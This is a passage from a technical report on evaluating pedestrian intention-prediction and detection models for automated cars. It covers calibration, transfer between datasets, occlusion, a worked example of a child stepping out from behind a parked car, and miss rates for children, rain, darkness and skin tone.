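| 30 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.08, and the MCE is 0.20. Both depend on where the tester draws the boundaries between groups, so the researchers used a method that adapts the boundaries to the data.

Models with nearly the same classification scores can differ widely in calibration. On full JAAD, with averaged predictions, I3D and SPI-net had F1 scores of 0.51 and 0.50 and AUCs of 0.74 and 0.71, but their expected calibration errors (ECEs) were 0.09 and 0.22. ECE is an average, so a model with a low ECE can still be poorly calibrated for one group of predictions. In the same test, ResNet50 had an ECE of 0.04 but a maximum calibration error (MCE) of 0.44.

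A well-calibrated model can still be useless. ConvLSTM did no better than guessing on PIE, with an AUC of 0.50, yet its ECE of 0.09 was better than PCPA's 0.12. ECE also treats overconfidence in "crossing" and "not crossing" equally, although overconfidence in "not crossing" is far more dangerous for a pedestrian. An approver would want to know how well the crossing probability itself is calibrated, particularly near the value at which the car starts to brake.

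### Pre-training and recalibration

Pre-training means training a network on a large general dataset before training it on the task. Gesnouin and colleagues compared an I3D that started from random values with one pre-trained on Sports-1M, a large set of sports videos. In the ordinary test, pre-training raised the AUC on PIE from 0.55 to 0.72 and cut the average ECE across the three test sets from 0.166 to 0.074.

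With averaged predictions, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell only from 0.096 to 0.077, and on full JAAD it rose slightly. AUC still improved on all three test sets, by 0.04 to 0.09. These calibration figures are hard to interpret because averaging three models makes extreme scores less extreme, which can by itself improve the calibration of overconfident models.

The team also tried methods that adjust a model's confidence. Temperature scaling divides the model's raw outputs by a constant chosen on validation data. It gave the lowest average ECE in the ordinary test, 0.042, but 0.085 with averaged predictions, worse than every alternative except the I3D without pre-training. The constant was fitted to one collection and may not suit another. With a method that replaces the fixed weights of the last layer with probability distributions, ECE instead fell from 0.070 to 0.042. This result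 is promising but comes from only one network and two groups of recordings.

### One model for both collections

Good scores on several data sets do not show that a model transfers if a separate version was trained for each. In their 2025 paper on TrajFusionNet, Landry and Akhloufi used a separately trained model for each of three test sets and took the consistent results as a sign of less overfitting. In September 2026, they wrote that this common practice can inflate reported performance. They trained TrajFusionNet+ on PIE and full JAAD together, without the car's speed as an input, and tested it on each. They also ran separate experiments on removing speed, so the effect of removing it can be distinguished from that of joint training.

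| Test set | Training data | Speed input | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | PIE | Yes | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| PIE | PIE | No | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| PIE | Both | No | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Full JAAD | Full JAAD | Yes | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.73 |
| Full JAAD | Full JAAD | No | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Full JAAD | Both | No | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.65 |

On PIE, removing speed accounts for more than half of the fall. On full JAAD, the fall in AUC comes entirely from joint training, which lowered recall from 0.84 to 0.62. The jointly trained model therefore missed 38 per cent of the people who crossed, up from 16 per cent, while its accuracy rose by a point.

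Other models did worse. The 2021 feature-fusion model had a recall of 1.00, a precision of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.50 on full JAAD, so it predicted "crossing" for nearly every pedestrian. The original TrajFusionNet has the same five scores on PIE as PCPA, probably because of a copying error, so it is unclear how far the new version outperforms the original on that dataset.

This test is easier than Gesnouin and colleagues' test because the model has trained on both collections. It measures how much performance drops when a single model has to work in two places, but it cannot show how well the model would work in a third.

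### Pedestrian detectors

In *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection*, Hasan, Liao and colleagues (2020) trained detectors on CityPersons, recorded in 27 cities in Germany and neighbouring countries, and tested them on Caltech, recorded in Los Angeles. They averaged the miss rate over settings ranging from one false alarm per 100 images to one per image. In the main test, they counted only people at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65 per cent visible.

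When trained on CityPersons and tested on Caltech, four of the five specialised pedestrian detectors had more than double the miss rate they had when trained on Caltech. Cascade R-CNN, a general object detector, did about as well with either training set. A lack of training data cannot explain the higher miss rates, since CityPersons contains about 19,000 different people and Caltech about 1,300.

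Hasan and colleagues blame poor transfer between datasets on designs adapted too closely to the popular benchmarks, for example in the preset box shapes from which a detector starts. Their comparison of two versions of the same network, which differed only in these adaptations, supports this well. After training on CityPersons, the adapted version did worse on Caltech than the plain one. A later study, *Pedestrian Detection* (2022), also found that general detectors usually transfer better than specialised ones.

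All detectors, including Cascade R-CNN, did much worse in the reverse test, when they were trained on Caltech and tested on CityPersons. Caltech averages one person in every three images, so a detector trained on it gets few examples of crowds.

A pedestrian detector trained on varied data can perform nearly as well in new cities as one trained on images from those cities. Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 11.2 per cent on CityPersons after training on that dataset, and 12.8 per cent after training only on two large collections gathered mostly from the web and surveillance cameras. No model that predicts crossing has transferred as well between PIE and JAAD, perhaps because people's shapes vary less from place to place than their reasons for crossing.

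### Streets in India

*Pedestrian Intention and Trajectory Prediction in Unstructured Traffic Using IDD-PeD* (Bokkasam, Gangisetty and colleagues, 2025) introduced a data set from dense Indian traffic. It has about 5,000 labelled pedestrians, selected from over 100 hours of driving by day and night. Most are in places without a crosswalk or signal. People often hesitate, stop or change direction after starting to cross, and drivers seldom give way, even at crosswalks. The recording car's median speed was 30 km/h, whereas the car used to record the PIE data set is stationary in much of the footage.

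| Model | AUC: PIE | AUC: JAAD | AUC: IDD-PeD | F1: PIE | F1: IDD-PeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCPA | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| MaskPCPA | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.25 |
| SF-GRU | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.26 |

AUC is a fairer measure for this comparison than F1, because F1 also falls when crossings are rarer. Bokkasam and colleagues used 70 per cent of their data for training and 30 per cent for testing, so the models had apparently learned from Indian streets before the test. The scores therefore suggest that a manufacturer may not be able to restore a design's performance by collecting local data and retraining it. They don't measure how well a model trained elsewhere works on Indian streets.

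Within the Indian data, PCPA's AUC was higher where there were no crosswalks or signals (0.72) than where there were some (0.66), so their absence does not by itself explain the low scores. A better explanation may be that drivers seldom give way, so a model can rarely use a slowing car as a cue. Shuffling the speed input on the Indian data would test this.

### Large pre-trained models

Vision-language models are trained on huge general collections of images and text, and researchers can test them on clips without any training on crossing data. The result is a kind of transfer score, as long as the model was not trained on the test clips.

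*Pedestrian Intention Prediction via Vision-Language Foundation Models* tested GPT-4V and three smaller models in this way on JAAD, PIE and FU-PIP, a set of city scenes with only 94 test cases. The paper concludes that the large models consistently outperform conventional ones, but its results do not support this. The table compares GPT-4V with the trained model that had the highest AUC on each set.

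| Test set | GPT-4V, accuracy / AUC | Best trained model, accuracy / AUC |
|---|---|---|
| JAAD | 0.74 / 0.67 | 0.70 / 0.70 |
| PIE | 0.81 / 0.74 | 0.91 / 0.90 |
| FU-PIP | 0.74 / 0.69 | 0.73 / 0.71 |

GPT-4V is slightly more accurate on two sets and has a lower AUC on all three. Because FU-PIP has 94 cases, its margin of error is about nine percentage points. GPT-4V also predicted only about half a second ahead, whereas the trained models' PIE scores appear to be the published ones for predictions one to two seconds ahead.

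GPT-4V's AUC varies less between places, ranging from 0.67 to 0.74, while PCPA's ranges from 0.50 to 0.86. But the team had tuned the written instructions on validation clips from all three datasets, so none of the datasets was entirely new to the model. OpenAI also has not published GPT-4V's training data, which may include clips from JAAD or PIE.

GPT-4V is also an old model now. *Seeing Beyond Frames* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro, without training on the task, outperformed existing methods on JAAD. *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf models performed worse than a smaller model trained for the task. After further training, the best of them beat its accuracy by 9 per cent. That study used first-person clips of a virtual-reality scene, so the result may not carry over to a car's camera on a real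 street.

### A car approved for one city

A car approved only for Toronto does not have to work in Ukraine or India, because an approval covers only stated operating conditions. A low score on data from other places does not show that the system fails under those conditions, and no one can convert such a score into a failure rate for Toronto.

The objection is weaker for a system sold in many places because, as Landry and Akhloufi point out, developers generally do not retrain a car's models for each environment. Even in one city, the model's input changes over time as carmakers replace cameras, new streets open, and people put on winter coats, which do not appear in PIE's footage.

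A new camera alone can change the input considerably. A person's height in the image is

h = fH/Z

where H is their real height, Z their distance and f the focal length of the lens, measured in pixels. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 metres tall at 20 metres is 85 pixels tall. A wider lens with f = 700 makes them 60 pixels tall, as if they stood almost 29 metres away from the old camera. A different frame rate changes the apparent motion as well. Sixteen frames last 0.53 seconds at 30 frames a second and 0.64 seconds at 25, so the same walk looks a fifth faster from frame to frame.

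The JAAD and PIE datasets come from the same laboratory and have the same task and similar labels. If a model trained on one does much worse on the other, it depends on details of the recordings, and an approver has reason to expect problems with the next camera or season too. The manufacturer can check this within the approved city by leaving one district, month or camera out of the training data, then testing on it and measuring calibration again each time. If the scores stay about the same, a poor result on JAAD matters much less for that approval.

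## Tests with hidden and partly hidden pedestrians

Parked vehicles, signs and other pedestrians often hide all or part of a person the car has to avoid, even in its own city and with its own camera. This causes three problems, each of which tests a different part of the system.

A pedestrian may be partly hidden, for example when a parked car covers their legs. This tests the detector, which has to recognise a person from what remains visible and draw a box accurate enough for estimating distance. A pedestrian may also disappear for some frames, for example while walking behind a van. This tests the tracker, which has to continue the same track when they reappear, and the action model, which receives a track with a gap in it. Or a pedestrian may be completely hidden until they step into the road, as in a 2026 collision with a child in Santa Monica. This mainly tests the planner, which has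 to set a speed before there is anyone to detect.

### How few hidden people the crossing data contain

PIE and JAAD contain little evidence about hidden or partly hidden pedestrians. Kotseruba and colleagues found no occlusion in 82 per cent of the observations in PIE, 85 per cent in JAAD's behavioural subset and 75 per cent in full JAAD. The person was partly or fully occluded for more than half of the frames in only 1 to 2 per cent of the samples.

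If the same share applies to people, the PIE test has 7 to 14 heavily occluded pedestrians out of 719, and the behavioural subset has 3 to 6 out of 276. With ten people, one more correct answer raises accuracy by ten percentage points. The accuracy of the three models the team examined fluctuated unpredictably on occluded samples, which the team attributed to the lack of data for both training and testing.

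The labels record how much of a person is hidden but not which part. Someone whose legs are behind a car can have the same label as someone whose head is behind a sign, even though the missing cue is gait in the first case and gaze in the second. Some of the crossings that every model missed involved occlusion, but Kotseruba and colleagues could not investigate further because the labels lacked this information.

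### Grades of occlusion and miss rates

Detection benchmarks have more hidden people, and most sort them by how much of the person is visible. CityPersons divides the area of a box around the visible part by the area of a box around the whole body, and labels the person "bare" from 90 per cent upwards, "partial" from 65 to 90 per cent and "heavy" below 65 per cent. KITTI labels people more coarsely, as fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded or unknown. For bicycles, *Objective Bicycle Occlusion Level Classification using a Deformable Parts-Based Model* (2025) criticises such levels as subjective and proposes a repeatable grading based on the visible parts.

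The table gives miss rates in per cent. The CityPersons figures come from a comparison in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025), and the KITTI figures come from *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026).

| Benchmark and detector | Visible | Partly hidden | Heavily hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| CityPersons, CSP (2019) | 7.3 | 10.4 | 49.3 |
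| CityPersons, BGCNet (2020) | 6.1 | 8.0 | 43.9 |
| CityPersons, F2DNet (2022) | – | – | 32.6 |
| KITTI, YOLOv8x (2026 test) | 3 | – | 27 |

In each row, light occlusion adds a few points to the miss rate, and heavy occlusion multiplies it by roughly seven to nine. Comparing the rows does not measure how much detectors improved between 2022 and 2026, because the two benchmarks grade occlusion differently and the CityPersons figures are averages over several false-alarm rates. The usual headline score on CityPersons excludes all pedestrians in the "heavy" group.

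The "heavy" group is also broad, since it includes people who are 60 per cent visible and people who are 5 per cent visible. A detector could improve its score in this group by finding more of the more visible people and still miss everyone with only their head showing.

Feifel and colleagues suggest grading by cause as well. They use images in which annotators have assigned every pixel to a person or an object, which shows whether an object or another pedestrian covers someone. In the CityPersons validation set, they found 364 people hidden mainly by objects, 438 hidden mainly by other pedestrians and 130 hidden by both. The cause matters because the car may still brake for a group if the detector misses one person but finds the others. If it misses a person alone behind a parked car, there is no one beside them to trigger the brakes.

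Their results, however, cover only the 1,617 clearly visible people. They count as safety-critical the 348 who stand within about 22 metres, the distance allowed for stopping from 30 km/h. With a low enough confidence threshold, each of the 44 detectors they trained missed at most one of the 348, but even the best then raised about one unrelated false alarm in every two images. This definition of safety-critical excludes a half-hidden person ten metres ahead, who is in at least as much danger as a visible one.

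### Which part of the body is hidden

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) studied occlusion by body part. They ran eight detectors on about 195,000 pedestrians from 31 European cities. The labels show which of 17 points on each person's body, such as the left ankle or the nose, are visible. For each point, the researchers compared the detectors' miss rate when it was hidden with their miss rate when it was visible.

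On average, the detectors missed 22 per cent of all pedestrians at a confidence threshold of 0.25. A hidden point on the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points, a hidden point on the upper body by 12 and a hidden point on the head by 5. Parked cars, the most common obstacle beside the road, typically hide the lower body and so cause the type of occlusion that detectors handle worst.

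A tester cannot add these figures together, because they do not measure separate effects. A car that hides an ankle usually hides the knee too, and people with hidden legs may also be farther away. The labels also count a point as hidden when the person's own body covers it, so anyone facing away from the camera has hidden eyes. The effect for the head may therefore be small partly because detectors have no trouble with people seen from behind, so it is weak evidence that they can detect someone whose head is hidden by a sign.

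The detectors differed greatly. A hidden left ankle raised the miss rate by 6 percentage points for Cascade R-CNN, which missed under 6 per cent of people overall, and by 33 points for YOLOv12-X, a general detector from 2025. MGAN, designed in 2019 for occluded pedestrians, had the highest overall miss rate, 42 per cent, and a hidden left ankle added 32 points. A detector designed for occlusion can therefore fail on new data, so an approver needs to see results by grade for the detector being approved.

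Onyenweaku and colleagues got a similar result when they covered parts of people in training images to prepare a detector for occlusion. Average precision rose by about four percentage points on KITTI's hard cases but did not improve on CityPersons. Covering parts of an image at random may not be similar enough to the way parked cars and crowds hide people.

### Full-body boxes for hidden people

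Azarmi and colleagues point out that crossing models depend heavily on PIE's human-drawn boxes, which enclose a pedestrian's whole body even when something hides part of it. An annotator can infer the position of hidden legs from other frames of the video, so a model tested on PIE receives the position of a pedestrian's feet even when a car hides them.

A detector can learn to do this too, at least in part. Onyenweaku and colleagues compared detected boxes with human-drawn ones on KITTI, where annotators also outline the whole person. The median ratio of detected to drawn height was between 0.99 and 1.00 at every grade of occlusion. But 15 per cent of the detected boxes for largely occluded people were more than 10 per cent too short, compared with 1 per cent for visible people. Software that estimates distance from box height would place such a person at least 11 per cent too far away, for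 example at 22 metres instead of 20. These figures exclude the 27 per cent of largely occluded people for whom the detector produced no matching box.

The same paper shows that a car can often detect when a pedestrian it has found is partly hidden. The program estimates the distance in two ways, from the height of the person's bounding box and from the nearest surface inside the box. For one visible pedestrian, the two estimates were 10.5 and 10.7 metres. For one behind an object, they were 20.8 and 13.6 metres, because the nearest surface belonged to that object. A score based on this disagreement separated heavily hidden from visible people with an AUC of 0.91, and partly hidden from visible people with an AUC of 0.78. The planner could slow the car when the score suggests a poor view, but the method cannot help with people the detector has missed, because they have no box.

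### A model that fills in missing frames

In *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how well a model predicts whether pedestrians will cross the road when they are hidden for part of the video. For each of 15 frames, the model receives the corners and centre of the pedestrian's bounding box and the car's speed.

The program first deletes between one and five of the 15 frames, either scattered or consecutive. A mask M has the value 1 for each deleted frame and 0 for each visible one.

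The second step is reconstruction by a diffusion model, a type of network best known for generating images. In training, the program adds random noise ε to a complete sequence X₀ over 100 steps. After k steps the sequence is

X_k = √ᾱ_k X₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_k) ε

where ᾱ_k falls from nearly 1 towards 0, so that almost nothing but noise remains at the end. The network learns to estimate the noise, using the visible frames as a guide. To fill a gap, the program starts with pure noise and removes it step by step. At each step it takes the visible frames from the real observation and only the deleted ones from the network:

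X_(k−1) = M × (network's estimate) + (1 − M) × (value from the observation)

In the last step, a second network receives the completed sequence and outputs the probability that the person will cross. Both networks train together.

The table compares the model with TrEP, an earlier model that uses the same inputs but does not reconstruct missing frames. Each cell gives accuracy and AUC.

| Consecutive frames missing | New model, PIE | TrEP, PIE | New model, JAAD | TrEP, JAAD |
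|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 / 0.94 | 0.88 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.91 |
| 2 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.92 | 0.85 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.84 / 0.92 |
| 4 | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.94 | 0.84 / 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.89 / 0.93 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.83 / 0.91 |

With scattered gaps, the new model's accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on PIE and from 0.88 to 0.87 on JAAD. Reconstruction seems to explain much of this robustness. With five scattered frames missing on PIE, removing the diffusion model lowered accuracy from 0.90 to 0.83 and AUC from 0.95 to 0.82. PCPA, which also uses images and posture, lost more as the gap grew, falling on PIE from 0.81 with one missing frame to 0.71 with five consecutive missing frames.

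The paper's comparison with PCPA on JAAD is less reliable because the two models' results cannot come from the same test cases scored in the same way. With one scattered frame missing, the new model's accuracy and F1 are both 0.88, which is possible only if at least 44 per cent of the test cases are positive. PCPA's accuracy of 0.86 and F1 of 0.60 are possible only if at most about 25 per cent of the cases are positive.

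The task was also easier than the one in the 2021 benchmark. The model predicted whether the person would cross at the 16th frame, one thirtieth of a second after the last frame it received. A car at 50 km/h travels less than half a metre in that time. The answer could also be partly predicted without any information about the pedestrian, since a version that received only the car's speed had an accuracy of 0.79.

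Errors in the bounding boxes reduced performance far more than missing frames did. In a test on PIE with five scattered frames missing, Liu and colleagues added random noise, apparently measured in pixels, to the boxes.

| Standard deviation of the noise | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| 2.5 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Most people in PIE are between 60 and 120 pixels tall, so 2.5 pixels is 2 to 4 per cent of their height. For someone 100 pixels tall, the boxes that were more than 10 per cent too short on KITTI would be off by more than ten pixels. The results with clean boxes therefore probably overstate how well the model would work with boxes from a real detector, particularly for people who are partly hidden just before or after the gap.

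### What artificial masks leave out

Liu and colleagues chose the masked frames at random. These masks differ in several ways from a real parked van blocking the view.

The most obvious difference is duration. Five frames last 0.17 seconds, and a person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 23 centimetres in that time. Walking the length of a 5-metre van takes about 3.6 seconds, much longer than the half-second of video the model receives. A short gap between two visible positions is easy to fill. A straight line between the two boxes might do nearly as well as the model, but the paper does not report that comparison.

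Random masks also tend to hide frames that matter little to the prediction. A mask covering five consecutive frames can start at 11 positions in a 15-frame sequence, and only one of these hides the last frame. A van parked at the kerb, by contrast, often hides people just as they are about to step out, when the planner most needs the prediction.

A mask deletes a frame and leaves the surrounding frames perfect. A person passing behind a real van disappears gradually, and their box may shrink or jump before the detector loses them. The tracker may then continue the track with someone else who comes out from behind the van. This error cannot happen with masked data, because the labels identify the person in each box. However, the mask as the paper defines it also removes the car's speed, which a parked vehicle could not hide from the car's own sensors.

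Real obstacles also affect how pedestrians behave. A person who is hidden from the car usually cannot see it either, so they may step out without the glance or pause that would have helped the model predict the crossing. If testers simulate an obstacle by deleting frames from a clip of someone who had a clear view of the car, the remaining frames still show how a person behaves when they know the car is coming.

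### A child behind a parked car

The third problem is geometric, and an example with assumed dimensions shows how large it is. A car 1.8 metres wide passes a parked car, leaving a gap of one metre between them. The moving car's camera is in the middle of the windscreen, two metres behind the front bumper. A small child, completely hidden by the parked car, walks into the road half a metre beyond the parked car's far end.

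Suppose the front bumper is 10 metres from the child's line of travel. The camera is then 11.5 metres short of the parked car's far corner and 1.9 metres to the side of it. The line of sight past that corner meets the child's line of travel

0.5 × 1.9/11.5 = 0.08 metres

short of the parked car's outer edge. When the child comes into view, they are therefore only 1.08 metres from the path of the moving car. They cover this distance in 0.72 seconds at a walking speed of 1.5 m/s, or in 0.36 seconds if they run at 3 m/s. At 50 km/h, the car travels 10 metres in 0.72 seconds, so the two would meet.

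The next table repeats the calculation for other speeds, using the half-second delay and 7 m/s² braking from the earlier stopping-distance example. In each row, the walking child comes into view at a moment when a car that did not brake would reach them just as they entered its path.

| Speed of the car | Distance when the child comes into view | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 10.0 m | 44 km/h |
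| 30 km/h | 6.2 m | 23 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 4.3 m | 11 km/h |
| 15 km/h | 3.3 m | stops just short |

Even 15 km/h leaves no margin, since a child who appeared slightly later could still be hit at about 7 km/h. If the child runs, a car at any of these speeds reaches the child before its brakes take effect. The same is true for the walking child if the delay is one second, the value that *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments for Automated Vehicle* uses.

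A better detector can shorten the delay, but not by enough to prevent these collisions. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detected the child in the first possible frame and braked fully with no delay would still hit the walking child at 26 km/h and the running child at 39 km/h. Earlier warning would have to come from a source with a different view, such as a roadside camera or another vehicle.

### Testing the choice of speed

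The planner can do more than the detector to prevent this collision. At 30 km/h, passing one metre farther from the parked car would bring the walking child into view 11.7 metres ahead instead of 6.2. The moving car needs 9.1 metres to stop, so with the same detector it would stop with more than two metres to spare instead of hitting the child at 23 km/h.

A car can't pass every parked vehicle at 15 km/h, and human drivers don't either. Developers have to decide how likely a hidden person is and what speed is acceptable in situations such as driving past a school at the end of the day or along a wide road with an empty pavement. Recall does not measure this decision, because a frame without a visible person has no pedestrian label to match.

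Testers can safely measure how well a car allows for hidden pedestrians, even with no pedestrian present. On an ordinary drive, they can record the car's speed and its distance from each parked vehicle it passes, then calculate how fast it would have hit a child who stepped out from behind that vehicle at the worst moment. The test report has to state the assumed speed of the child and reaction time of the car, because the result depends on them. A planner that slows down only once somebody is visible would do badly on this measure, however good its detector was.

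### What an adequate test set would contain

For partly hidden people, the set would include the visible share in pixels, the hidden body parts and the type of object blocking the view, with miss rates by distance for each. It would include people close to the car instead of excluding them as too difficult. Onyenweaku and colleagues used the CARLA simulator to render 573 scenes containing 3,293 pedestrians, with and without the obstacles, which gives the exact share of each pedestrian that is hidden. Running the detector on both versions would also show how many misses the obstacles cause, because everything else stays the same.

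Each group needs enough different people. If a detector finds all of 300 independently chosen people, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate for such people is below 1 per cent. If it finds all of ten, the miss rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. The KITTI results include only ten different heavily hidden pedestrians at 5 to 10 metres, where a car in city traffic has the least time to react.

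To cover pedestrians who disappear from view, the test set needs raw video of real obstacles, so that the car's own detector and tracker produce the bounding boxes. The pedestrians should be hidden for anywhere from a few frames to several seconds, and many should still be hidden in the last frame before the prediction. Some should come out and cross, and others should walk on along the pavement. In some clips a different person should come out, to test whether the tracker confuses the two.

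Tests with people who are hidden until they step out have to include the whole car, either in simulation or on a track with a dummy behind a parked vehicle. Most runs should have nobody behind the obstacle, because otherwise a developer could tune the car to expect a child every time. The testers would vary the gap, the speed limit and the child's speed, and record the car's speed before the child appeared, whether it hit the child, and how hard.

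## Tests with rare conditions and under-represented people

Darkness, rain and glare can make a pedestrian hard to detect even when nothing blocks the view. An unusual outline can too, such as that of a wheelchair user or someone carrying a large box. Ordinary recordings contain few such cases, so they have little effect on an average score. The 2021 benchmark also left out JAAD's clips filmed in darkness or bad weather. Testing these conditions therefore requires collecting cases on purpose.

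### Building a challenging test set

Testers start by listing conditions that could make the system fail. Surveys can supply many of these. Huang and colleagues sort what deserves attention in a street scene into eleven categories, which cover obstacles, unusual movement, weather and light. They also found that existing data sets cover these topics unevenly. Crash reports and the system's known errors add further entries. Each entry should state how the condition could cause a failure, so that the tester knows what to record. For example, low sun can reduce a person to a dark outline, so the test should include people standing between the camera and the sun.

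The tester then combines the conditions, because a detector that works on children and works in the dark may still miss a child in the dark. Even a short list of conditions produces many combinations.

| Factor | Values |
|---|---|
| Light | day, dusk, lit street at night, unlit street, low sun ahead |
| Weather | dry, rain, fog, snow |
| Person | adult, child, wheelchair user, adult with a large object |
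| Height in the image | over 100 pixels, 50 to 100, under 50 |
| View | front, back, side |

These values give 5 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3, or 720 combinations. With 300 people in each, the test would need 216,000 people, compared with 1,842 in all of PIE. Software testers often cover only every pair of values, such as fog with a child. About 20 well-chosen combinations can include every pair here, so the test would need about 6,000 people. Such a set can reveal a failure that two conditions cause together. It may not contain a child in the rain on an unlit street, so the tester adds the most dangerous combinations of three values by hand.

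To fill each combination, the tester can search existing recordings, drive at the right time and place, stage scenes with actors, or generate images. Glare is fairly easy to find in recordings that include the time and the car's position and heading, because these show when the camera was pointing towards a low sun. The people and streets in the test should not appear in the training data. Choosing cases because one detector missed them makes that detector look worse than its rivals, so the tester should avoid this too.

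The tester chooses how often each condition occurs in such a set, so the average over the set does not measure the failure rate on the road. An approver needs the miss rate in each condition and the share of encounters that happen in it. Suppose 90 per cent of encounters happen on dry days, when the detector misses 0.5 per cent of people, and 2 per cent happen on rainy nights, when it misses 30 per cent. In every 100 encounters overall, there would be 0.6 misses on rainy nights and 0.45 on dry days.

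### Rain, darkness, fog and glare

In *Dark-Skin Individuals Are at More Risk on the Street*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested four general object detectors and four designed for pedestrians on 8,311 street images from four collections. They counted only people at least 50 pixels tall with little or no occlusion. Annotators sorted the images containing such people by weather and found 277 rainy images and 3,800 dry ones, but could not tell for another 1,840.

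The team later revised the study and renamed it *Bias Behind the Wheel*. The table gives the revised version's average miss rates in per cent. The last two rows cover only BDD100K, a driving data set from four cities and the only one of the collections with skin-tone labels.

| People and detectors | Dry | Rain |
|---|---|---|
| All adults, general detectors | 8 | 8 |
| All adults, pedestrian detectors | 28 | 50 |
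| Light-skinned people in BDD100K, general detectors | 5 | 18 |
| Light-skinned people in BDD100K, pedestrian detectors | 46 | 74 |

Within BDD100K, the miss rate of general detectors more than tripled in rain, but the first row, which compares all adults, shows no effect. This is probably because the rainy and dry images come from different mixtures of the four collections, so the first row also reflects differences between cities and cameras. The BDD100K comparison may itself include effects of darkness, since some of the rainy images may have been taken at night. To isolate the effect of rain, a tester would have to film the same streets at the same hour in both kinds of weather.

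Darkness also affected some detectors much more than others. In the first version of the study, Cascade R-CNN, a general detector, missed 7 per cent of adults by day and 11 per cent at night. ALFNet, a pedestrian detector, missed 27 per cent by day and 65 per cent at night, probably because it was trained on daylight images. The revised version also found more misses at night.

Li and colleagues also graded the images by average pixel brightness and by contrast, which is how much the brightness varies across the image. Both measures describe the whole image, so a person in a dark coat beside a bright shop window can count as well lit. A better measure would compare the person's brightness with that of the background directly behind them.

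The average is even less useful for glare, because low sun makes part of the image very bright and leaves the people in front of it dark. Fog and snow were too rare in the four collections to test.

### Children and skin tone

An approver can exclude fog from the operating conditions, but an approval for city streets has to include children. For years, detectors have missed children more often than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods, most of them now outdated. It found that 27 of the 33 missed children more often, and that the average miss rate across all the methods was 1.3 times as high for children as for adults.

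The newer detectors that Li and colleagues tested did no better in this respect. In the revised results, they missed an average of about 44 per cent of children and 24 per cent of adults. The relative gap is largest for the best detectors. Cascade R-CNN missed about 27 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults, so it was about five times as likely to miss a child as an adult.

The team attributes the gap mainly to size, since children have smaller bounding boxes and detectors miss small boxes more often. Because the data included 19,524 adults and 591 children, they repeated the comparison with random samples of the adults and found nearly the same gap. This is expected, since a random sample of adults has about the same miss rate as the full set. Comparing children with adults of the same height in the image would show whether size explains the whole gap.

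The 50-pixel minimum also leaves out many distant children. With the focal length of 1,000 pixels used earlier, an adult 1.7 metres tall appears 50 pixels tall at 34 metres, while a child 1.1 metres tall must be within 22 metres to appear that tall. A car at 50 km/h on a wet road needs about 31 metres to stop. At that distance, the test includes the adult but not the child.

The results on skin tone changed much more between the two versions of the study. The first version reported that detectors missed dark-skinned people 7.52 percentage points more often than light-skinned people, and its title was based on this finding. Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* repeated the figure. In the revised version, the average difference is less than one point at every level of contrast, and the detectors sometimes miss light-skinned people more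 often.

Two detectors had caused almost all of the original gap. YOLOX and RetinaNet each missed 38.78 per cent of dark-skinned people, compared with 8 and 11 per cent of light-skinned people. The average gap for the other six detectors was 0.2 percentage points. Two detectors are unlikely to miss exactly the same share of 789 people, so the identical figures suggest an error in processing the images. In the revised version, YOLOX missed 3 per cent of dark-skinned people in dry weather and 14 per cent in rain.

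The correction does not rule out a difference in poor light. At the lowest contrast, the average miss rates were 45 per cent for light-skinned people and 44 per cent for dark-skinned people, but the published percentages imply that only 46 dark-skinned people were tested at that contrast. An earlier study that Khoshkdahan and colleagues cite found 2.8 per cent lower precision for darker-skinned people in low light.

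### Posture, carried objects and wheelchairs

Besides occlusion, Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied how posture affects detection. They computed from the same labelled joints whether each person's legs were together or apart and whether an elbow was bent by at least 90 degrees. The data set's labels gave the direction each body faced. The table gives average miss rates over eight detectors, calculated from the published differences and group sizes.

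| Posture | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Legs straight and together | 27% |
| Legs apart or a knee bent | 20% |
| Elbows straight | 24% |
| At least one elbow bent | 19% |
| Seen from the side | 26% |
| Seen from the front | 23% |
| Seen from behind | 19% |

The detectors were worse at detecting people seen from the side, as those crossing in front of a car usually are, and people standing with their legs together, as those waiting at the kerb often do. Every difference stayed in the same direction when the team counted only people more than 110 pixels tall, so distance alone cannot explain the differences. Cascade R-CNN again had the smallest differences.

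Detectors missed people with a bent elbow less often, and a bent elbow often means that someone is holding a phone, carrying a bag or pushing a cart. This is only indirect evidence about carried objects, because nobody labelled what people had in their hands. A large box or an umbrella may hide enough of the body to have the opposite effect. The study has no separate results for people who are crouching, crawling or lying in the road.

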